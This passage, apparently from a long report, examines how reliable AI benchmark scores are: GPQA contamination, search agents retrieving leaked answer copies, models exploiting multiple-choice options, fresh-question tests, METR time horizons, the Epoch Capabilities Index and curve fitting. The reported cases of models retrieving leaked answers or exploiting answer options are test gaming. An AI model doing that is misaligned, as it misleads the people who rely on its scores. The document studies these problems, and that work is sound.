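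Leaks through web search appear to matter less for GPQA. Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on the main set, four times per question. The agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of GPQA in 1.9% to 4.2% of runs. They were no more accurate on those runs than on the others, but the affected questions may have been harder, so Han and colleagues reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked. The accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell.

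Across the three benchmarks, blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on the affected questions by about 15%. A loss of 15 points on 4% of runs would change the overall GPQA score by only 0.6 points. The agents' GPQA scores also barely changed when they had no web access. But the detector checked only for Hugging Face addresses, so it would have missed answers on other sites.

### Missing options and changed wording

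A multiple-choice test can also reward a model for spotting which option looks right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger test modelled on GPQA, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPQA's designers took measures against such shortcuts, so this result may not apply to GPQA.

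Reasoning could make models better at exploiting the answer options, which would inflate recent scores more than old ones. The evidence is mixed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), when models saw the options without the question, reasoning improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It finds that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to performance elsewhere if models reason before they see the options, but in a normal GPQA run they see the options from the start.

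Chandak and colleagues also ran the opposite test on GPQA Diamond. They removed the options, asked 17 models to write their own answers, and kept 126 questions that were specific enough to have a single correct answer. The best models reached 60%, and scores fell by more than 20%, so the options clearly help. The result also counts against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers should be able to write them without the options. It doesn't rule out a weaker kind of memory, in which a model recognises the right option only when it sees it.

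Another approach is to change the question and see whether the score drops. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" on two general-knowledge tests, and accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. The largest drops suggest that some models were matching familiar answers. But models may also have learned that such an option is rarely correct, which would lower their scores even if the questions had not leaked.

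Rewording questions to test for memorisation has a similar weakness. A model that memorised the original wording should do worse on a paraphrase. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail the original question and then solve the paraphrase, so some changes in their answers are just inconsistency. A drop in score after rewording is convincing evidence of memorisation only if many more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

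Tests for memorisation that use only a model's answers are also becoming less reliable. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) examined methods based on questions about passages that may or may not have been in a model's training data. Newer models did well whether or not they had been trained on the passage, apparently by reasoning out the answers.

### Fresh questions

New questions of the same kind give a cleaner comparison. GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems, and in 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues introduced a newly written counterpart, GSM1k. A model that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. Han and colleagues cite the GSM1k results as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

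*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. A language model writes a template for each problem, along with one program that picks new numbers and another that calculates the answer. The second program must reproduce the original answer before it is used to label new versions. Experts checked 220 of the resulting competition problems and accepted all of them.

The 16 models in the study averaged 84.5% on the problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, but only 70.3% on rewritten versions, and every model's score fell. In some cases, a model solved the original problem but then reused a feature of that solution on the new version, where the changed numbers made it invalid. The drop was half as large for AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. Scores hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, a set that is at least as hard but much less widely used, so the rewriting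 itself probably did not make the problems harder.

According to the leak formula, a 48% leak with perfect recall would cause the drop seen on AIME 2024. A leak of that size in GPQA would put Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score at about 91% instead of 95.5%. The formula also helps explain why the models did no worse on fresh versions of GSM8K, even though GSM8K is the most widely circulated of the four sets. Its problems are easy for the models, so memorised answers can raise their scores only a little.

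Cheng and colleagues also produced 871 variants of GPQA Diamond questions. Average scores on the originals and the variants were both about 79%, within 0.2 points of each other. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the maths results, because code can't compute the answers to many GPQA questions and they don't use these variants to measure familiarity.

Newly written science tests provide further evidence that the progress is real. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, with original questions by olympiad medallists and working scientists. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks, compared with 92% on GPQA. The olympiad questions need a short written answer and are not multiple choice. OpenAI had also discarded some tasks that its own models could solve, which probably lowered GPT-5.2's score.

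A model that had merely memorised GPQA could not have reached 77% on FrontierScience's new olympiad-level problems. But we can't use FrontierScience to tell whether GPT-5.2's GPQA score is a few points too high, because the two tests differ in difficulty and format. For example, if 30% of GPQA's questions had leaked and the model answered all of those correctly, its true score would be 89% instead of 92%, and 77% on a harder test is compatible with either.

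Independent reruns of GPQA, such as Epoch AI's, mostly match developers' scores, but they can't detect whether the questions leaked into a model's training data. A rerun gives the same model the same questions, so a memorised answer earns credit both times. Epoch AI warns that models may have been trained on the exact questions, which could inflate its results.

### Defences and their limits

Benchmark authors often put a canary string in their files, a unique code that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. This works only if every copy contains the string and every developer looks for it. Han and colleagues found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam from which other people had removed the string. The official pages for both datasets require permission to download, but someone with access can still post an open copy.

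Published logs of a model's answers can also leak benchmark questions, because they contain them. Epoch AI makes visitors to its GPQA logs solve a puzzle that keeps out automated programs. For models with search, Han and colleagues recommend blocking known sources of the questions and checking retrieved pages for exact matches. These checks need detailed records of the model's searches. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of six medical benchmarks, ran its main experiments on an agent whose search queries and visited pages are all visible.

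Private questions offer stronger protection. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set alongside its 2,500 public questions, and OpenAI has published only 160 of the more than 700 questions in FrontierScience. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones. But this check can miss contamination. In the MuSR experiment, training on near-copies also raised scores on questions the models had never seen, so public and private scores could both be inflated without a gap between them.

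LiveBrowseComp relies on facts less than 90 days old, which new models will eventually learn, so its questions have to be kept current. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that for models with web access, "a benchmark generated in the morning is acquirable that evening". It also points out that detection methods can find contamination but can never rule it out.

Cheng and colleagues' method makes it cheap to renew a benchmark when code can compute the answers. Specifications for all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100, and each further version only requires running a program. Experts still have to write and check new biology and chemistry questions at GPQA's level. To redraw the GPQA curve with uncontaminated questions, testers would also have to run every model since GPT-4 on the new set, but developers withdraw old models.

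## Replacing the percentage with an uncapped scale

Once the best models score above 95% on GPQA, their scores can't rise much further, even if the models keep improving. METR and Epoch AI, two research groups, convert test results to scales without a maximum. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, into one index. The two scales rank models similarly, but recent progress looks roughly exponential on METR's and roughly linear on Epoch AI's.

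### Turning success rates into task lengths

METR's time horizon relies on the fact that AI models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study from July 2025, extended the measure from software tasks to other kinds of test, including GPQA. It treats the chance of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

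*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 on GPQA and zero on a test without answer options. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (before accounting for guessing) by e^*β*, where *β* is the slope. On METR's software tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

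The table shows what the formula predicts for a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Success without answer options | Success with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 42% |

To estimate a horizon, METR reverses the calculation. If it has results for individual questions, it finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. If it has only an overall score, it can't estimate both values, so it assumes a slope of 0.6 and finds the horizon at which the average predicted success equals the score. METR tested this shortcut on its software tasks, for which it also had individual results. The two methods' estimates always agreed to within a factor of two, and usually to within 25%.

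The human times are often rougher than the scores. People attempted most of METR's software tasks, but for a mock AIME maths competition, METR estimated the times from the exam's format of 15 questions in 180 minutes. METR also raises its time estimates for tasks that people often fail. Participants completed only 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, so a task that took them ten minutes counts as about 14 minutes.

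### GPQA scores in minutes

A simplified case shows how a GPQA score becomes a length of time. Suppose that every question takes a person 30 minutes. Rearranging the formula gives

*h* = 30 minutes × *o*^(0.69/*β*),

where *o* is the guess-corrected odds, (*s* − 0.25)/(1 − *s*), for a score *s*. With a slope of 0.6 the exponent is about 1.16, so the horizon grows slightly faster than the odds. On GPQA, the guess-corrected odds doubled every 4.3 to 4.8 months until February 2026, which corresponds to a horizon that doubled about every four months.

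The next table applies this formula to four record scores, with two different slopes.

| Model | Score | Guess-corrected odds | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.09 | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 0.63 | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 87% | 4.8 | 3 hours | 18 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 15.7 | 12 hours | 12 days |

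These figures are illustrations, not METR's estimates. They show that the conversion works best when the horizon is close to the length of the questions. Halving the slope changes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon by less than a factor of two, but it changes Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12 hours to 12 days. Both values for Gemini 3.1 Pro are extrapolations, because no question in this example takes longer than half an hour.

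The same problem affects real benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope is much higher than 0.6. When METR applied the shortcut there, it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

### METR's results on nine benchmarks

METR's original study covered software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. On those tasks, the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In the July 2025 study, METR checked whether software was a special case, using nine benchmarks for which it could find both published scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

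| Type of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website through its interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | – |

GPQA belongs to the first row, so the four-month doubling in the simplified example is consistent with METR's results. METR found no type of task on which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Performance on computer-use tasks was about two years behind the first group but improved at a similar pace.

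The nine benchmarks are not a fair sample of human work, however. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and grade, which makes them easy to train on. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Both effects would make growth look faster than it is in other work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

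METR also warns that the time-horizon method works only if questions that take people longer are harder for models, and that on GPQA this relationship weakens as scores rise. GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on the longer questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly worse. METR leaves out any result with a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling the time a question takes people multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The best GPQA models therefore have no reliable time horizon, even though a formula will always produce one from their scores.

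Part of the weakness comes from GPQA having few questions and a narrow range of lengths. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because a key can be wrong on a short question as easily as on a long one. METR suggested further analysis of whether such errors explain the low slope of o3-mini, another OpenAI model.

The type of question may matter too. In a long software task, a model has to get many steps right in a row. If it completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Many GPQA questions, such as the one about two quantum states, depend instead on having the right idea. People may take longer on such a question because they are searching for that idea, and a model with the relevant knowledge can skip the search.

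### Joining tests that share models

Epoch AI's method doesn't need human times. It uses item response theory, a statistical approach that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark as a single exam question with a partial score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

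where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Taking log-odds of both sides gives *α*(*C* − *D*), so with only one benchmark, a model's capability is just its log-odds on that test, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

A steep slope means that a benchmark separates similar models well but covers a narrow range. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

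The method's main advantage is that it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. The hypothetical example below has two tests and three models, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (0) | – |
| B | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) |
| C | – | 73% (1) |

Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1, and set model A's capability at 0. Since A scored 50% on the easy test, that test's difficulty is also 0. B's log-odds on the easy test are 2, so B's capability is 2. B's log-odds on the hard test are −1, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above B's capability. C's log-odds on the hard test are 1, so C's capability is 4.

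Model B has scores on both tests, which makes it possible to compare A and C, and C is four units ahead. Based on this result, the missing scores should be 98% for C on the easy test and 5% for A on the hard one.

These four scores can't determine the slopes, though. The next table shows what happens if the hard test's slope is different.

| Slope of the hard test | Capability of A, B and C | Predicted score for A on the hard test |
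|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 6 | 12% |
| 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.7% |

If the models came out a year apart, progress would be speeding up in the first row, steady in the second and slowing down in the third, even though the observed scores are the same in all three. Testing A on the hard test would show which row is right. A larger overlap between tests therefore fills gaps in the data and also determines the spacing between models.

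The real data have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B in the example were those two models, one unit of capability would equal ten index points and C would be at 170. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each model. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any regular trend over time comes from the scores and the formula.

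### What the index does with GPQA

Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. For example, it raised scores on an early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, because 43% of the questions in the main tiers had faults. If a model has several scores on one test, such as at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This favours models with more attempts, for the same reason that a running record is biased upward.

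GPQA's ceiling is still uncertain on an uncapped scale. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% becomes 95% after the correction for guessing, which is 3.0 in log-odds. If six answers in the key were wrong and the ceiling were 97%, the same score would become 99%, or 4.6 in log-odds. An index can reduce this problem by including other benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a near-perfect GPQA score isn't enough to include a model.

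A near-perfect score gives only a rough estimate of capability. In the simple version of the index that *A benchmark is a sensor* uses, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The index therefore needs new, harder tests regularly. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

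Reducing each model to one number also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead of one, and adds human results to the same data. This describes specialised models better but no longer provides the single line that people want for a chart.

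### Fourteen points a year

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The record for earlier types of model rose by 6 points a year. The 13 record models in the recent rise fall close to a straight line, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026.

The next table compares the index with GPQA for models from the GPQA record, plus GPT-5.6 Sol. The last three GPQA scores come from Vals AI and the others from Epoch AI.

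| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% | 121.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% | 142.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 146.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 153.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 95.2% | 161.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are level on GPQA, but GPT-5.6 Sol is more than six points ahead on the index, a gap equal to about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Their 90% ranges, 152.5 to 157.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, do not overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol is also ahead on the harder physics tests.

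In November 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on its index, a new record and five points above GPT-6 Astra. The line Epoch AI had fitted to earlier records would have been at about 168 by then. Zvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 later that month. These comparisons are approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change older models' scores.

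### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

A steady rise of 14 index points a year sounds much less dramatic than a time horizon that doubles every few months, mostly because the vertical axes differ. Success depends on log₂ *h*, the logarithm of the horizon, in METR's formula and on *C* in Epoch AI's. If *C* and log₂ *h* measure roughly the same ability, *h* grows exponentially when *C* rises in a straight line.

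In a hypothetical example, the log-odds of a series of models on a test rise by one unit a year. Every task on the test takes a person one hour, none is multiple choice, and the slope in METR's formula is 0.6.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 6 minutes |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 19 minutes |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 3.2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 10 hours |
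| 5 | 3 | 95% | 32 hours |

Because the log-odds rise steadily, the time horizon more than triples every year. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate the whole table from any one column.

Real models follow this relationship fairly closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found that

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

It fitted the equation to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher R² than the combined estimate, at 0.97, but with only about ten models.

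In the paper's original units, the best models' capability was rising by 0.55 a year. Multiplying by 3.69 gives growth of about 2.03 a year in the natural logarithm of the horizon, which means the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a simpler conversion, in which a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. The horizon would then double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every ten months at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

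Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 score 150.0 and 155.0 on the index, so by this rule the horizon should have doubled. METR measured 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, which is about 2.5 times as long. The rule is approximately right, but not precise enough to date a particular level of ability to the month.

METR's raw scores show another version of the same relationship. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six points on METR's full set of tasks. This is because the task lengths range from one second to 16 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model would gain about six points each time its horizon doubled. On a test with such a wide range of task lengths, a percentage score can rise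 in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, at least until the score approaches 100%.

### Do these scales have natural units?

If the same results can produce a straight line or an exponential, it is not clear which one describes AI's abilities. Deciding between them would require a scale with equal intervals, where one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 21. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another would also require a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has.

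Epoch AI describes its index's scale as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that absolute values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that these equal intervals depend on the conventional choice of a logistic formula. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted real benchmark results as well as the logistic did (R² of 0.868 versus 0.864). The essay accepts that changing the formula would mostly affect small gaps between models and leave the broad trend much the same.

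It describes the choice of benchmarks as a bigger problem. Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the models of their day, so the tests change as the models do. If new tests get harder and also have steeper slopes, the formula has to separate the effect of better models on scores from the effect of different tests. This requires assuming that all benchmarks have the same S-shaped curve and differ only in its position and steepness. As the example with models A, B and C showed, an error in one slope is enough to make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down.

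This could affect the finding that progress sped up in 2024. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. METR's time horizons have a similar boundary between the shortest tasks, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of its set, and the rest. Scores began to rise faster at about the time models had mastered the shortest tasks. The two measures may therefore share a distortion rather than independently confirm the speed-up. As the essay says, the evidence is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the newer tests really did separate models more sharply and the index had adjusted for this correctly. Formal tests for acceleration depend on the same scales.

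Equal steps in minutes need not be equal steps in ability, although time horizons seem less exposed to this objection because minutes are a real unit with a real zero. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a larger gain than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On any exponential curve, the gain over the latest doubling time equals everything gained before it.

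The essay finds that conclusion implausible and offers another explanation for the exponential. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady improvement in a model would produce an exponentially growing time horizon. A mathematics student might spend weeks on an exam problem that a more advanced student solves in an hour, but few people would call the second student hundreds of times better at maths. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from their daily work about ten times as fast as the people METR had recruited to time them.

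### The defence of the scales

Defenders of time horizons reply that the exponential is not automatic. METR chose tasks with a wide range of lengths, but that did not guarantee that models' success would follow a logistic curve in the time humans take. On some tests it does not. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that weak trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which METR considers meaningless. Price was no better as a guide to the difficulty of freelance programming jobs, since OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive ones.

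They also point to progress that is obvious on any scale. Within a few years, models went from solving almost none of MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, to solving nearly all of it. The harder AIME followed, and then the International Mathematical Olympiad. Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change when models passed these tests or in what order.

An exponential relationship between difficulty and time also fits ordinary experience. A trip to buy groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, the time triples with every level. A model that masters one more level each year can then do tasks three times as long each year, even though its level rises linearly. This explains why the time horizon grows exponentially, but it also supports the critics' point that plotting the number of levels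 is equally reasonable.

The defence can hold even if a model with twice the horizon is less than twice as useful. Someone working with such a model on a long project steps in half as often, but each time has about twice as much code to check, faces more complicated mistakes, and understands less of what the model has done. Doubling the horizon might speed up such work by only 20%. On this view, the Opus comparison is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of usefulness, but it doesn't undermine the measurement itself.

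In a further comment on *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, one reader wrote that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so their charts don't disagree about the pace of progress. The essay says much the same about the charts but denies that either unit measures capability itself. Another reader noted that temperature is less simple than it looks. Different thermometers can give scales that agree only at the points used to set them, and a one-degree change is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists deal with this by choosing an outcome they care about and checking whether a measurement predicts it.

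By that standard, the index has passed a limited test. It predicts METR's time horizons better than GPQA does, but the index and the time horizons both come from benchmarks, mostly of tasks that a program can grade. The link to practical results is weaker. In METR's studies of software engineers, the measured effect of AI tools ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats, while the time horizon rose from about one hour to five.

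The essay suggests money as the least bad alternative. The amount customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, without a logistic formula. But using natural units doesn't establish how far to extend a curve. Another commenter extrapolated Anthropic's revenue and found that in about three years it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy.

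## How well a few points can tell curves apart

We still have to choose a curve after changing the vertical axis, and charts of record scores often have too few points to make the choice clear. In the March 2026 essay, Mollick drew exponential curves through results from GPQA and three other tests. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* counts only 5 models on the chart for GDPval, which compares AI work with that of professionals, and 9 on the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The chart for Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 20 types of puzzle, has 7.

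### Five points and three curves

Suppose five models, released at equal intervals, score 20%, 27%, 37%, 48% and 62%. The table shows three curves fitted to these scores, each with two adjustable constants, and their forecasts for the next two models. The exponential is a least-squares line through the logarithms of the scores, and the logistic is a least-squares line through their log-odds.

| Model | Score | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic |
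|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 28.3% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 37% | 38.8% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 48% | 49.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 62% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| 6 | – | 70.3% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| 7 | – | 80.8% | 111.7% | 79.7% |

Every curve fits all five scores to within 2.2 points, which is less than the standard error of a mid-range score on a 198-question test, but two models later their forecasts differ by more than 30 points.

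The usual measure of fit, R², hardly separates the curves either. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the scores' squared distances from their average. For the straight line, this is 1 − 16.3/1,118.8, or 0.985. It is 0.997 for the exponential and 0.996 for the logistic. All three values are high because the scores rose a lot, and almost any rising curve fitted to them would account for most of that variation.

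Where a curve is too high or too low can be more informative than the size of its misses. The straight line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so the scores curve upwards. According to the reply, the exponential on Mollick's chart for Humanity's Last Exam is too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those from April to October 2025. This pattern suggests that the scores curve less than the exponential does.

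Nine points are too few to be sure which curve fits best. If each point were equally likely to lie above or below the curve, independently of the others, the nine would form three or fewer groups of consecutive points on the same side about 14% of the time. The reply suggests that a straight line would fit about as well, but this is also a judgement by eye.

GDPval's five points lie very close to their exponential, but the last gain is smaller than exponential growth would give. GPT-5.2 scored 71%. A score that doubled every 237 days would have reached about 90% by the release of GPT-5.4 about three months later, but GPT-5.4 scored 83%. This counts against the exponential, though it is only one score. The reply's objection is that this 12-point gain is smaller than every earlier gain between neighbouring models, which ignores the time between releases.

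On Pencil Puzzle Bench, the apparent shape of the curve depends on one model, GPT-5.4. Four models scored below 10% over several years, then Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored far higher within a month of each other. That rise alone would look even steeper than an exponential, but adding GPT-5.4 makes the points look more like an S-curve. The chart also combines results from very different budgets, since GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per puzzle attempt at its highest effort setting, compared with $0.40 for o3.

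### METR's straight line in logarithms

METR's chart of time horizons has more models and covers a much wider range. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so the fitted curve for the horizon itself is exponential. Ge and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 for this fit.

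An R² of 0.98 still allows large errors. The line leaves 2% of the variation unexplained, so its typical miss is √0.02, or 14%, of the horizons' spread on the logarithmic scale. If that spread were three doublings, the typical miss would be 0.42 doublings, or about a third of a model's horizon.

The slope also depends on where the line starts. METR recalculated the slope in January 2026, after increasing its test from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows the doubling times.

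| Start of the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely tests the revision, because METR reused the original estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

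With either set of tasks, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. A single exponential would give the same doubling time from any starting date, apart from noise. Growth therefore seems to have sped up, even though one straight line fits the record with an R² of 0.98.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

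### An S-curve through the same models

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record models. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month peaks, was 6 June 2025. This contradicted METR's claim that any such point lay far in the future. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they also called continued exponential growth plausible.

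The position of the bend depends heavily on the last few models. These are METR's estimates for five of them, on the original tasks.

| Model | Release date | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 | 28–94 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 48–165 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 109 | 48–235 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 68–281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 | 81–411 |

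The horizons rise unevenly, by about 13 minutes a month, and their intervals are wide enough that the true path could curve upward or downward. The fit also implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, because a logistic is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, where the horizons of o3 and Grok 4 suggest a value of roughly 100 minutes.

METR's next record model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. This was above the simple logistic's ceiling of 200 minutes, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the result couldn't rule the curve out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the same month as Ge and colleagues' paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours is well above the ceiling, so the simple logistic failed almost at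 once.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' main argument uses a more complicated model, which divides ability into two parts:

horizon = *A* × base × (1 + *B* × reasoning).

*A* and *B* are constants. "Base" is what a model can do without long chains of reasoning, and "reasoning" is how much those chains add. The base and reasoning terms each follow their own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't use such chains.

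When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If three technologies each raise the horizon by 2% a month, it grows by about 6% a month. When one of them levels off, growth falls to about 4%, and it stops only when all three have levelled off. A new technology can speed growth up again, so a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving.

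In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning would pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026, and time horizons would then level off unless another breakthrough followed.

Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their mean squared errors, using METR's estimated horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
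|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Two-part model, logistic | 204 |
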